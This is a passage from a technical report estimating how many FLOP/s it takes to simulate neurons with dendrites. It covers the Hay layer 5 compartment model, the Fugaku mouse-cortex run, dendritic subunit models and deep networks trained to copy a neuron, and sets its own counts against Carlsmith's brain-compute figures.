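Hay and colleagues modelled the thick-tufted pyramidal cell of layer 5b, one of the main output cells of the cortex. Its apical dendrite, a long branch from the top of the cell body, rises through all the layers above and ends in a tuft. Shorter basal dendrites spread around the cell body. Ordinary sodium spikes start near the cell body, and slower calcium spikes start in the apical dendrite, 600 to 1,000 µm from the cell body.

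The two zones interact. In the model, a brief pulse of current at the cell body produced one spike that travelled back up the apical dendrite. A small input at the far end of the dendrite raised the voltage at the cell body by only 2.5 mV and produced no spike. When the pulse and the input came within 5 ms of each other, they set off a calcium spike, and two more sodium spikes followed at the cell body. A point neuron has only one voltage, so it cannot represent the second zone.

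The team let an evolutionary algorithm adjust 22 parameters, mostly channel densities, until the model reproduced 20 measured features of real cells to within two or three standard deviations. Models fitted only to the calcium spike were not guaranteed to respond properly to steady current at the cell body, and one model that matched the cell body's firing couldn't produce a calcium spike even under intense stimulation of the dendrite. Matching both zones required many kinds of channels at both ends of the cell, and these channels account for most of the model's computation. The model is still in use. *Predicting neural responses to intra- and extra-cranial electric brain stimulation* uses it for its pyramidal cell.

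### Counting the layer 5 cell

Hay and colleagues divided each cell into about 200 compartments on average, each at most 20 µm long, and included ten active currents in Hodgkin-Huxley form. *Computational Modeling of Genetic Contributions to Excitability and Neural Coding* reports that the cell body has all of these currents except the muscarinic potassium current, and that the apical dendrite has all except the persistent sodium current and two of the potassium currents. The basal dendrites have only a leak current and the I_h current, and the short piece of axon has only a leak current.

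The Hodgkin-Huxley count of about 116 FLOP per step is roughly 33 for each channel variable, including two exponentials, plus the FLOP for the voltage equation. The table applies the per-variable rate to the layer 5 cell, with two variables for each current that both activates and inactivates and one for each of the others. It adds 6 FLOP per current for multiplying the conductance terms and summing, 10 for the calcium concentration where there are calcium channels, and 16 for solving the tree. All the figures are this report's own calculations.

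| Kind of compartment | Channel variables | Currents, including leak | FLOP per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apical dendrite | 10 | 8 | 404 |
| Cell body | 15 | 10 | 581 |
| Basal dendrite | 1 | 2 | 61 |
| Axon | 0 | 1 | 22 |

If half the compartments are apical and half basal, one step of the whole cell takes about 47,000 FLOP, and the apical half accounts for 86% of it. A cell with three quarters of its compartments in the apical tree would need about a third more FLOP. The coupling between compartments, which a point neuron lacks, accounts for only 7% of the total.

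The original study's model had no synapses because the team stimulated it with injected current, but a brain estimate needs them. A common synapse model has a rising and a falling exponential, which takes about 7 FLOP per step. If a program keeps one running total for excitation and one for inhibition in each compartment, the synapses add 2,800 FLOP to a step, or 6%. If it updates each of 10,000 synapses separately, they add 70,000 FLOP, more than all the ion channels together require. Synapses can share a total under the same condition as in a point neuron. Even NMDA synapses, whose effect depends on voltage, can share one inside a compartment if they don't saturate, because they are all at the same voltage.

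The count assumes a time step of 0.025 ms, the default in NEURON, the simulator that Hay and colleagues used. The next table shows how the totals change with this and the other choices. All the arithmetic is this report's own.

| Version of the cell | FLOP per step | FLOP per ms | FLOP/s | Multiplier | 10^11 neurons (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synapses, 0.1 ms step | 4.7×10^4 | 4.7×10^5 | 4.7×10^8 | 4.7×10^4 | 4.7×10^19 |
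| Merged synapses, 0.025 ms step | 5.0×10^4 | 2.0×10^6 | 2.0×10^9 | 2.0×10^5 | 2.0×10^20 |
| 10,000 separate synapses, 0.025 ms step | 1.2×10^5 | 4.7×10^6 | 4.7×10^9 | 4.7×10^5 | 4.7×10^20 |
| As above, with 600 compartments | 2.1×10^5 | 8.4×10^6 | 8.4×10^9 | 8.4×10^5 | 8.4×10^20 |

The last row is there because the published compartment figures are hard to reconcile. Two hundred compartments of at most 20 µm each make at most 4 mm of dendrite, but large layer 5 cells usually have 10 mm or more, which would take at least 500 compartments of that length. Either the average includes smaller cells, or many of the compartments are longer than 20 µm.

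The highest figure in the table is about 18 times the lowest, which is a modest range for this subject. The second row is the most useful central figure. It is about 1,700 times the figure for a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model. The number of compartments contributes a factor of 200, the shorter time step a factor of 4, and the extra channels a factor of 2.

Multiplying by 10^11 neurons is again generous, because it counts each small cell of the cerebellum as if it had the dendrites of one of the largest cells in the cortex.

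### Where the figure of 10^24 comes from

Carlsmith estimated the compute needed for a detailed compartment model by working backward from a deep network that David Beniaguev and colleagues had trained to copy the layer 5 cell. By his estimate, the network needs about 10^7 FLOP per simulated millisecond. It reportedly ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model, so Carlsmith multiplied its FLOP count by about 1,000 and got 10^10 FLOP per millisecond for the detailed model. That is 10^13 FLOP/s for one cell, a multiplier of 10^9, and 10^24 FLOP/s for 10^11 cells. He offered this as a loose figure and gave it little weight in his conclusions. He thinks it less than 10% likely that matching the brain's performance requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

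The direct count for the same cell is 5,000 times lower. Even the highest count in the table, for 600 compartments and 10,000 separate synapses, is about 1,200 times lower. Missing channels can't explain a difference that large, because each apical compartment would have to take hundreds of thousands of FLOP per step instead of 404.

The step from running time to FLOPs is the weak point. For two programs D and N,

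FLOP_D / FLOP_N = (time_D / time_N) × (rate_D / rate_N)

where the rate is how many useful FLOPs per second each program gets out of its hardware. The ratio of running times equals the ratio of FLOPs only if the two rates are the same. They are unlikely to be the same here. NEURON traditionally runs on ordinary processors and works through a tree in an order that leaves much of the hardware idle. A deep network consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do extremely fast.

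Suppose that NEURON performs 10^9 useful FLOP/s on one processor core, and that the network performs 10^13 on a V100, a tenth of that processor's capacity. The network's rate is then 10,000 times higher, but it runs only 2,000 times faster, so the detailed model needs one fifth as many FLOPs as the network. One fifth of the network's 10^10 FLOP/s is 2×10^9, the same as the direct count (own arithmetic). The agreement is partly luck, since both rates are round guesses, but the calculation shows that a network can run thousands of times faster than a detailed model while doing more arithmetic.

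The 2011 study provides another test of the figure of 10^13 FLOP per simulated second. Its evolutionary algorithm ran 1,000 candidate models for 500 generations, or about 500,000 candidates in total. The search took two to five days, on either 240 ordinary cores or 1,024 cores of an IBM BlueGene/P supercomputer. Five days on the larger machine would give each candidate at most 885 seconds on one core. At 5×10^9 FLOP/s per core, a generous figure for that hardware, this allows 4.4×10^12 FLOP per candidate. To test the response to steady current, the program had to simulate three current steps, about six seconds of activity if each lasted as long as in the experiments. At 10^13 FLOP per simulated second, this would have taken 6×10^13 FLOP, about 14 times what the machine could have supplied (own arithmetic).

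The search left out synapses, but on the direct count, including them would at most roughly double or triple the computation. A more serious doubt is whether the team used variable time steps, which would have saved arithmetic between spikes and would narrow the margin. At 2×10^9 FLOP/s, each candidate would have used less than 1% of the supercomputer's available compute. General-purpose simulation code often runs at a few per cent of a processor's peak or less, so the direct count is believable, but the search would also have been possible with a cell that needed ten or a hundred times as much computation.

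### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

Researchers have now simulated neurons of this type at the scale of a whole mouse cortex. The Allen Institute and Japanese partners modeled each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments and ran the simulation on the Fugaku supercomputer, which took no more than 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity (GeekWire, November 2025). Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part, said such detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. The model covers 86 connected brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a different brain simulator, gives the Fugaku model's size as 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 nodes. That is about 2,900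 synapses per neuron.

The machine's capacity puts an upper bound on the FLOPs used per neuron. All 158,976 nodes can perform 4.42×10^17 FLOP/s, so the nodes in this run could perform about 4.1×10^17 FLOP/s, or 1.3×10^19 FLOP over 32 seconds. Divided among 9 million neurons, this allows at most 1.4×10^12 FLOP per neuron per simulated second, a multiplier of 1.4×10^8. For 10^11 neurons, the bound is 1.4×10^23 FLOP/s (own arithmetic). The bound isn't quite strict, because 442 petaflops is a measured benchmark result and the theoretical peak is somewhat higher.

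It is also very loose. Feng and colleagues estimate that the mouse simulation ran at 7.31×10^15 FLOP/s, which is 1.8% of the capacity of the nodes it used. If the run sustained that rate for the full 32 seconds, each neuron took 2.6×10^10 FLOP per simulated second. That would lower the multiplier to 2.6×10^6 and the total for 10^11 neurons to 2.6×10^21 FLOP/s.

Such low use of the hardware is normal for brain simulation. Feng and colleagues' own simulator ran 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each node can do 1.2×10^14 FLOP/s, and together they sustained 2.4×10^16 FLOP/s, about 1.1% of their combined capacity (own arithmetic). The paper also reports 91% weak-scaling efficiency, which measures how well the speed holds up when the model and the machine grow together. A program can score highly on this measure even if its processors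 spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

| Basis | FLOP/s per neuron | Multiplier | 10^11 neurons (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct count, layer 5 cell | 2.0×10^9 | 2.0×10^5 | 2.0×10^20 |
| Fugaku, estimated rate | 2.6×10^10 | 2.6×10^6 | 2.6×10^21 |
| Fugaku, full capacity | 1.4×10^12 | 1.4×10^8 | 1.4×10^23 |
| Carlsmith, from running times | 10^13 | 10^9 | 10^24 |

The neurons on Fugaku were simpler than the layer 5 cell. The team simulated the cortex in Neulite, using "perisomatic" neurons. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* explains that this model keeps the reconstructed shape of a real cell but places the main ion channels around the cell body and replaces the axon with a simplified one. Most dendritic compartments therefore need only a leak current and coupling to their neighbours, which take about 22 FLOP per step by the method above. A neuron with 300 such compartments,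 an active cell body and 2,900 separately updated synapses would take 1.1×10^9 FLOP/s (own arithmetic).

The estimated rate on Fugaku is about 24 times higher than that. A shorter time step would explain part of the difference, and so would an exponential function that takes more operations. Vector processors may also add operations, because they carry out the same instruction on a whole block of numbers even when the program needs only some of the results. The 7.31 petaflops may also describe only the busiest part of the run. Direct counts like the ones above probably underestimate the number of operations that working code executes by something like a factor of ten.

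The neurons simulated on Fugaku were simpler than the layer 5 cell, so the figure based on Fugaku's full capacity, 1.4×10^12 FLOP/s, doesn't quite rule out 10^13 FLOP/s for that cell. Leaving synapses aside, a 200-compartment cell with channels throughout its apical tree takes about nine times as much computation as one with passive dendrites, and nine times 1.4×10^12 is slightly more than 10^13. The figure based on the estimated rate, 2.6×10^10 FLOP/s, does rule it out if that rate holds for the whole run, because nine times that figure is still about 40 times too small.

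Arkhipov thinks that a whole macaque brain of 6 billion neurons could fit on the full Fugaku system. Whether it fits depends mainly on memory. At the same speed per neuron, simulating one second of macaque activity would take about six hours, and simulating one second of 10^11 neurons would take about four days if a machine of Fugaku's speed could hold them (own arithmetic). He also stressed that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate." The simulated mouse cortex has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and no detailed sensory input. Neulite accepts only one kind of synapse, places synapses at random on each neuron's tree within the rules of the network, and by default drives its neurons with constant current. The run is therefore good evidence of how much computation 9 million trees require, but provides little evidence of whether computing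 them this way reproduces what a cortex does.

### How much of the tree can a modeller drop?

Some ways to reduce computation leave the tree's shape unchanged. Storing the channel rates in tables instead of computing exponentials cuts the layer 5 cell's computation by a little more than half (own arithmetic). Hay and colleagues' results also suggest that not every channel is needed. In the 899 models that reproduced the calcium spike, the acceptable density of several apical channels ranged down to zero, which the team took to mean that a combination of other channels could replace the missing one. Without the muscarinic and Kv3.1 potassium currents, an apical compartment would need 19% fewer FLOPs.

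The team also found that active dendritic channels seem to have little effect on how the cell body responds to steady current. A modeller who only needed to reproduce that response could make every dendrite passive and use about a ninth of the computation. But the model would then lose the calcium spike and the ability to detect inputs that arrive at both ends of the cell at the same time.

The simulator can also vary its time step, lengthening or shortening it to keep the error below a set limit. The NEURON documentation says these adaptive methods can improve speed, accuracy or both. They work best when little is changing. Each incoming spike abruptly changes the input to a cell in a network, and the solver has to stop for it. The reference neuron receives 10,000 spikes a second, or one every 0.1 ms on average, so adaptive steps couldn't be much longer than that and would save at most a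 factor of about four over steps of 0.025 ms (own arithmetic).

Replacing the dendritic tree with a smaller one saves more computation. Neuron_Reduce, which Oren Amsalem and colleagues published in 2020, turns each main branch and everything growing from it into a single unbranched cylinder. It moves each synapse and channel to the point on the cylinder where a current would affect the cell body as it did from the original location, then merges synapses that become equivalent. Amsalem's team reported that simulations of cells with 10,000 to 100,000 synapses ran 40 to 250 times faster, with voltages close to those of the full model.

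These are running times again, but both versions run in the same simulator, so they are a much better guide to FLOPs than a comparison between NEURON and a deep network. Applied to the layer 5 cell with 10,000 separate synapses, the speed-up would reduce the estimate to between 2×10^7 and 1.2×10^8 FLOP/s, a multiplier of roughly 2,000 to 12,000, and the total for 10^11 neurons to about 10^18 or 10^19 FLOP/s (own arithmetic). The same factor doesn't apply to the version with merged synapses, because part of the speed-up comes from the merging. The method loses accuracy mainly for events inside the dendrites. It preserves each input's effect on the cell body, but two inputs that lay on separate branches may become neighbours on the cylinder and start to affect each other.

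*Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites* (Naud, Bathellier and Gerstner, 2014) reduces the neuron to two compartments, one for the cell body and one for the apical dendrite. Each compartment has a pair of equations that approximate the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and measured response functions describe how current in one compartment reaches the other. A step of such a model takes perhaps 40 FLOP. At 0.1 ms per step, that is 4×10^5 FLOP/s, a multiplier of 40, or one five-thousandth of the full tree's FLOP/s (own arithmetic).

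The team tested the model on recordings from layer 5 cells, with fluctuating current injected into both the cell body and the apical dendrite. Carlsmith reports a coincidence rate of 50%, or 72% after allowing for the cell's own variability. Comparable models score up to 76% when current enters only at the cell body, so including the dendrite reduced accuracy only slightly. A two-compartment model can therefore predict most of a layer 5 cell's behavior when it receives input at two points.

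Real input arrives at thousands of points, and nobody has run the equivalent test with such input. De Schutter told Carlsmith that there is no reliable way to measure how a neuron responds to a specific pattern of synaptic input across its dendrites and over time. Modellers therefore usually judge a reduced tree by how well it matches a detailed one, but the detailed one is also incomplete. For example, Hay and colleagues left out NMDA spikes, which arise when neighbouring synapses fire together, because they had too little data on where the receptors are. Shaul Druckmann, another of Carlsmith's experts, does not think it is obvious that the usual compartment models capture what a neuron does.

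## How much do dendrites add when they are treated as simple subunits?

A subunit model lets branches of a neuron process their inputs separately, but it leaves out the ion channels and voltages of a compartment model. It sorts the synapses into groups, usually one for each stretch of dendrite, and combines them like this:

output = g( Σ_j c_j × f( Σ_i w_i x_i ) )

The inner sum adds up one group's inputs x_i, each multiplied by its synaptic weight w_i. The function f is that group's nonlinearity, c_j sets how strongly group j affects the cell body, and g is a final nonlinearity for the whole cell. Modellers often choose a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) for f. On its steep part, inputs that arrive together have more effect than they would separately, and its flat top represents saturation. Some versions have several layers, in which outer subunits feed into inner ones.

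Adding ten simple dendritic subunits to a point neuron can increase its FLOPs by as little as 11%. With a different way of counting synapses, the same ten subunits make the reference neuron require more than six times as many FLOPs.

### Why a tree limits the arithmetic

Carlsmith credits the argument for a small increase to Dario Amodei, a technical adviser on his project. Amodei suggested that many forms of dendritic computation amount to nonlinear operations on sums of subsets of a neuron's inputs. Because dendrites form a branching tree, the number of these operations can't exceed the number of inputs.

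Carlsmith says that graph theory can prove this, but he omits the proof because of its length. The basic reason is that two functions applied in a row to one signal are equivalent to a single function, so a new nonlinearity matters only where signals meet. Each meeting point on a tree turns two or more signals into one, so a thousand inputs can meet at no more than 999 points (own reasoning).

In Carlsmith's example, each addition takes one FLOP and each nonlinearity takes ten. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 FLOP for the additions and 10 for its nonlinearity, or 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten subunits, each subunit adds 100 inputs and applies one nonlinearity, which takes 110 FLOP, or 1,100 for all ten. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies the final nonlinearity, which takes another 20 FLOP and brings the total to 1,120. Each subunit therefore increases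 the point neuron's total by 11 FLOP, ten for the subunit's nonlinearity and one for adding its result at the cell body.

With at most one nonlinearity per input, the neuron needs up to 1,000 additions and 1,000 nonlinearities, or about 11,000 FLOP, so the maximum increase is about 11-fold. This maximum depends on the FLOP assumed per nonlinearity, here about 10. According to the endnotes that Open Philanthropy published with the review, a standard sigmoid takes about 4 FLOP, which would lower the maximum increase to 5-fold. That figure counts an exponential as one operation. If an exponential takes ten, as in Izhikevich's count for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the sigmoid takes 13 FLOP and the maximum increase is 14-fold (own arithmetic).

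Without the tree structure, the FLOP count could be far higher. If each of 1,000 subunits received all 1,000 inputs, the additions alone would take a million FLOP (own arithmetic). The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told Carlsmith that the argument rules out this kind of scaling, because activity in one part of a tree can't quickly influence distant parts. He found the argument very interesting but wanted a more precise formal version.

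The argument depends on four assumptions: each nonlinearity takes few FLOPs, groups don't share synapses, branches don't send signals back to one another, and the program adds up every input at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. The last assumption does the most to keep the increase small.

### When synapses cost nothing between spikes

Carlsmith points out that the comparison changes completely if the program counts synapses only when spikes arrive, as for the reference neuron, but still recomputes every subunit at every step.

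If a neuron has 1,000 inputs that each spike once a second, an average of one spike arrives per 1 ms time step. A point neuron then needs 1 FLOP for the spike and 10 for its nonlinearity, or 11 per step. With 100 subunits, the subunit nonlinearities take 1,000 FLOP, adding their results takes 100, and the spike and final nonlinearity take another 11. The total is 1,111 FLOP, about 100 times as much as the point neuron. With 1,000 subunits it is 11,011, about 1,000 times as much (own arithmetic, following Carlsmith's example). The subunits add the same number of FLOP as before, but the ratio is larger because the point neuron now needs 11 FLOP instead of 1,010.

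The next table applies both methods to the reference neuron's 10,000 synapses, with 1 ms steps. All the calculations are this report's own. The multiplier and the brain total are based on the method that counts synapses only when spikes arrive.

| Subunits | FLOP per ms, synapses counted per spike | Increase | Multiplier | 10^11 neurons (FLOP/s) | FLOP per ms, synapses counted every step | Increase |
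|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1 | 2 | 2×10^15 | 10,010 | 1 |
| 10 | 130 | 6.5 | 13 | 1.3×10^16 | 10,120 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1,120 | 56 | 112 | 1.1×10^17 | 11,110 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 11,020 | 551 | 1,100 | 1.1×10^18 | 21,010 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 110,020 | 5,501 | 11,000 | 1.1×10^19 | about 110,000 | 11 |

In the last row, the two methods give almost the same total because the subunits dominate both. The tree therefore still limits the total FLOP/s, even though it doesn't keep the increase small. With 10,000 inputs and 1 ms steps, a neuron of this kind can't need more than about 1.1×10^8 FLOP/s, roughly an eighteenth of the direct count for the layer 5 compartment model. The multiplier for a neuron with 1,000 subunits is about the same as Ray Kurzweil's allowance of 1,000 calculations per spike. Carlsmith's upper allowance of 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse would cover about 89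 subunits.

Most modellers use far fewer than 1,000 subunits. Stephen Baccus, another expert Carlsmith consulted, recalled an estimate by Bartlett Mel that around five would be enough. With five subunits, the reference neuron needs 75 FLOP per millisecond, a multiplier of 7.5 (own arithmetic).

A program might also recompute the subunits less often. Paul Christiano suggested collecting inputs over several time steps and then calculating the pattern of output spikes for the whole period. The program could also recompute a subunit only when one of its synapses receives a spike. In a two-layer model, each spike would then need one addition, one subunit nonlinearity, two operations to replace the subunit's old result at the cell body, and the final nonlinearity. The total is 23 FLOP per spike, or a multiplier of 23, regardless of the number of subunits (own arithmetic). However, synaptic effects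 fade over time, so a subunit's sum keeps changing after the last spike. The program can't merge these changes across subunits as it can in a point neuron, because each subunit's sum passes through its own nonlinearity.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019) gives a much smaller figure. Eliasmith thinks that dendritic nonlinearities might roughly double the computation, but he is describing a model where spikes through synapses already account for most of it. Without subunits, the reference neuron uses only half of its 20 FLOP per millisecond on incoming spikes. Doubling the total would add another 20 FLOP per millisecond, which is enough for fewer than two subunits at 1 ms steps (own arithmetic).

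He also gives a reason why dendrites could reduce the compute a whole-brain model needs. His models of attention need more neurons than seems biologically realistic, and he expects that certain dendritic nonlinearities would greatly reduce the number. This could lower an estimate based on a task-functional model, but not one that starts with 10^11 neurons, because that fixes the number of neurons in advance.

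### Spikes that travel between branches

In a real dendritic tree, as in the layer 5 cell, spikes can start in the dendrites or travel back into them from the cell body. A branch's response then depends partly on what the rest of the neuron has just done. The formula leaves this out because it only passes signals toward the cell body.

Dendritic spikes may be common. Carlsmith cites 2017 recordings from living animals by Moore and colleagues, in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use energy, so he thinks this finding, if it holds up, suggests that dendritic spikes are useful for something.

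*Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits* describes one way to keep the subunits and add the missing influence. In its simulations, a branch's response curve did not depend on where a second input arrived within a different subtree. When both inputs were in the same subtree, the curve depended on exactly where their effects met. Treating large subtrees as separate units therefore seems safer than treating every small branch as a separate unit.

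Feedback between the dendrites and the cell body need not add much computation. Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that models whose causal connections form loops can quickly come to require a lot of computation, while tree-structured models are comparatively easy to compute. He thought tree-structured models stayed manageable even with this feedback, and expected it to increase the computation by only a small constant factor, though complicated local interactions made him less certain. The compartment model supports his main point, since solving for all its voltages takes only about 16 FLOP per compartment at each step, even though current flows in both directions between compartments.

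Feedback can still increase the compute each subunit needs. The model has to track recent spikes, and brief dendritic spikes may require shorter time steps. With 0.1 ms time steps, 100 subunits would need about 1.1×10^7 FLOP/s instead of 1.1×10^6 (own arithmetic), but compute would still grow in proportion to the number of subunits, not its square.

### What accuracy do the subunits buy?

As with reduced trees, the main tests of subunit models measure how well they reproduce a detailed compartment model.

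Poirazi and colleagues (2003) fitted a two-layer network to a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron. Carlsmith reports that this network explained 94% of the variance in the cell's response, against 82% for a one-layer network. The dendritic layer therefore removed two thirds of the variance that the one-layer network left unexplained. The inputs were highly varied patterns of synaptic activation, spread unevenly over the dendritic tree. Each synapse apparently received spikes at a constant rate during a trial, and the networks predicted the cell's average firing rate, not the timing of its spikes.

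Fluctuating inputs gave a different result. *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* (Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues, 2018) simulated a pyramidal cell from layer 2/3 of the visual cortex, with 629 excitatory and 540 inhibitory synapses. The excitatory synapses were divided into 13 groups. Those in each group were close together on the dendritic tree and switched together between about 5 and 20 spikes a second. The inhibitory synapses varied between 20 and 30 spikes a second. The cell therefore received roughly 14,000 to 29,000 spikes a second, more than the reference neuron's 10,000 (own arithmetic). The team adjusted these inputs until the voltages in the simulated dendrites resembled recordings from living mice.

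They then removed the cell's ability to spike at the cell body and tested how well subunit models could predict the voltage there. A single subunit that gave each input a realistic time course and then added the inputs together explained about 90% of the variance, with or without a global nonlinearity at the end. A model with 23 subunits in six layers explained only 91.5%. Across a wider range of input rates, synchrony and clustering, extra layers never improved the prediction by more than 2%.

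Other cell types gave similar results. For a cerebellar granule cell, simple addition reached 95%. For a hippocampal pyramidal cell, one subunit with a global nonlinearity explained more than 90%, and five subunits explained more than 95%.

The channels in the dendrites do still affect the cell's response. When Ujfalussy and colleagues removed them, along with the NMDA receptors, each excitatory input had a smaller and shorter effect at the cell body. The active dendrites had mostly changed the size and duration of each input's effect, which a model can include by using different constants, with no extra computation per step.

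Going from one subunit to 23 takes about twelve times as much computation but reduces the unexplained variance only from about 10% to 8.5%. If all synapses in a subunit share the same time courses, one subunit takes about 26 FLOP per step. About 12 of these update the running totals for fast excitation, slow excitation and inhibition, and the rest combine the totals and apply the nonlinearity. For the reference neuron at 1 ms steps, the one-subunit model needs about 5×10^4 FLOP/s, a multiplier of 5, and the 23-subunit model needs about 6×10^5 FLOP/s, a multiplier of roughly 60 (own arithmetic).

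Ujfalussy and colleagues sent every input to a subunit through two parallel channels, one fast and one slow, each with its own nonlinearity. This improved accuracy more than increasing the number of subunits from one to 23 had, and it only doubles the arithmetic within each subunit.

The test favours simple models in two ways. The predicted voltage excluded spikes at the cell body, and the team acknowledges that the 5 to 10% of variance left unexplained could matter for spike timing and network behaviour. When the team added a mechanism that generated spikes at random according to the predicted voltage, the model predicted spike times with limited precision. Most of the unexplained variance came from sodium spikes in the dendrites, so the model does worst on the events that make dendrites look like separate processors. The team suggests giving the subunits simple equations for generating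 and passing on spikes.

It is still unsettled whether a neuron needs separate subunits at all. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that most evidence for them comes from cells kept alive in a dish, which receive simpler inputs than cells in a brain. Ujfalussy and colleagues show that simple inputs can be misleading. Two of their model cells responded very differently to a short volley of up to 40 inputs, but almost identically to lifelike input. Two others responded alike to the volley but differently to lifelike input, because the NMDA receptors in one of them became less responsive with repeated use.

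Li and colleagues (2019) removed the branches altogether. Their model is a point neuron with an extra current that represents interactions between synapses at different places on the dendritic tree. According to the paper, the model captures the voltage at the cell body of a neuron with complex dendrites. Carlsmith cites the paper as a reason to expect a small increase in computation, but leaves it out of his table of prediction tests, which lists each model's inputs and score, so it is weaker evidence about accuracy than the other two papers.

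A point neuron of this kind can also require a lot of compute, depending on how many interaction terms it needs. If one term could represent the interaction between total excitation and total inhibition, it would add only a few FLOP per step. If the current needed a separate term for every pair among 100 dendritic regions, the 4,950 terms, at two FLOP each per step, would require about 10^7 FLOP/s, a multiplier of 1,000 (own arithmetic).

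### Druckmann's objection

Shaul Druckmann accepts that small multi-layer models are manageable to compute but doubts that they capture what a neuron does. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019* (2019), he calls them "really just a guess" about how a neuron responds to realistic inputs. A detailed model contains so many nonlinear equations that there must be some inputs for which only a giant network could imitate it. Nobody knows how often a neuron receives such inputs in normal life.

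He is particularly wary of tests with random inputs. Dendritic nonlinearities have more effect when nearby synapses are active at about the same time, and there is evidence that this happens in living animals. Randomly scattered inputs may therefore make a neuron look simpler than it is. One neuron-modelling competition assumed that inputs are random and that dendrites merely add them up. It then injected the resulting current into the cell body, so it too bypassed the dendrites.

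The 2018 study partly addresses this concern, because its inputs arrived in clusters and produced dendritic voltages like those recorded in living mice. But the modellers chose where to place the clusters, and the match covered three summary statistics of the voltage, not the pattern of inputs to a real cell.

Druckmann also cites the network that David Beniaguev and colleagues trained to copy a layer 5 cell. The network needed seven layers when the cell had NMDA currents. Other features might require many more, and Druckmann says the true number is unknown. But the size of the network needed to imitate a cell doesn't set a minimum for the FLOP/s needed to model it. If the detailed layer 5 model is accurate enough, a computer can run it directly at about 2×10^9 FLOP/s.

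Calcium is Druckmann's main example of something that even detailed models oversimplify. It moves around inside a neuron and affects some of the ion channels, but most compartment models reduce it to a concentration that rises and falls with the currents. The 2018 study went further and held the calcium concentration in its simulated cell constant to save running time. A subunit model that matched that cell perfectly would therefore still omit any effects that changes in calcium have in real neurons.

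Druckmann would still be extremely surprised if working models of human intelligence included much biophysics. He expects them to look more like giant networks of simple artificial neurons, and he thinks engineers can produce the same kinds of nonlinearity more efficiently in other ways. His objection therefore matters much less for a task-functional model than for emulation.

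## What does a deep network trained to copy a neuron cost?

A surrogate network is an artificial neural network trained to reproduce the input-output behaviour of a detailed neuron model. The best-known one copies the layer 5 pyramidal cell and takes about 2×10^10 FLOP/s, or 2×10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. By a direct count, this surrogate needs more arithmetic than the detailed model it copies. Later networks match the same simulated cell slightly better with as little as 2.5×10^6 FLOP/s (own calculation), so the first figure mostly reflects the kind of network its designers chose.

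### Copying a simulated cell

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried to measure how complicated a neuron's behaviour is by training networks of many sizes to reproduce it. They posted a first version in April 2019, and the journal *Neuron* published the final one in 2021.

They used Hay and colleagues' layer 5 cell model unchanged. It has 639 compartments, and they put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each, for a total of 1,278 inputs. The excitatory synapses had fast AMPA receptors, whose response doesn't depend on voltage, and NMDA receptors, which are voltage-dependent and stay open for tens of milliseconds.

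The input spikes were random, with an average rate that varied over periods of 10 milliseconds to a second. Longer compartments received more spikes. The paper equates this input to 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving 1 spike a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving 4, for a total of 16,000 spikes a second (own arithmetic). The cell fired about once a second.

The network had to predict, for every millisecond, whether the cell would spike and the voltage at its cell body. Beniaguev's team first tried fully connected networks but could not get a good fit. They succeeded with a temporally convolutional network, in which each layer computes weighted sums over the recent outputs of the layer below. It had seven layers with 128 units each.

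On new inputs, the network explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 mV. Its spike predictions had an AUC of 0.9911, which is the probability that the network rated a random millisecond in which the cell spiked as more likely to contain a spike than a random millisecond in which it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

That is less impressive than it looks, because the cell is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. The team turned the network's probabilities into spikes by setting a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which produces about two false alarms a second for a cell that fires once a second (own arithmetic). But a predicted spike that comes one millisecond late counts as both a miss and a false alarm, and the team reasonably points out that such a prediction is still quite good.

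Networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.9769 on the full cell and 0.9913 on the cell without NMDA receptors. The team concluded that the need for depth comes mainly from these receptors.

### From layers to FLOP/s

In a network of this kind, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, provided the program stores the recent outputs of every layer. Carlsmith assumed that each unit looks back over 35 ms of the layer below:

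first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million

six further layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million

The network's total is about 9.2 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond, which Carlsmith rounds to 10^7. At two FLOP each, that is 2×10^10 FLOP/s per cell, a multiplier of about 2 million, and 2×10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith's text and table differ by a factor of two because a multiply-accumulate can count as one operation or two. Counting it as one gives 10^10 FLOP/s per cell and 10^21 for the brain. This report counts each addition or multiplication as one FLOP, so the higher figures are the right ones to compare with the other models.

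Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, put the same network at around 10 million parameters, which agrees with Carlsmith's count.

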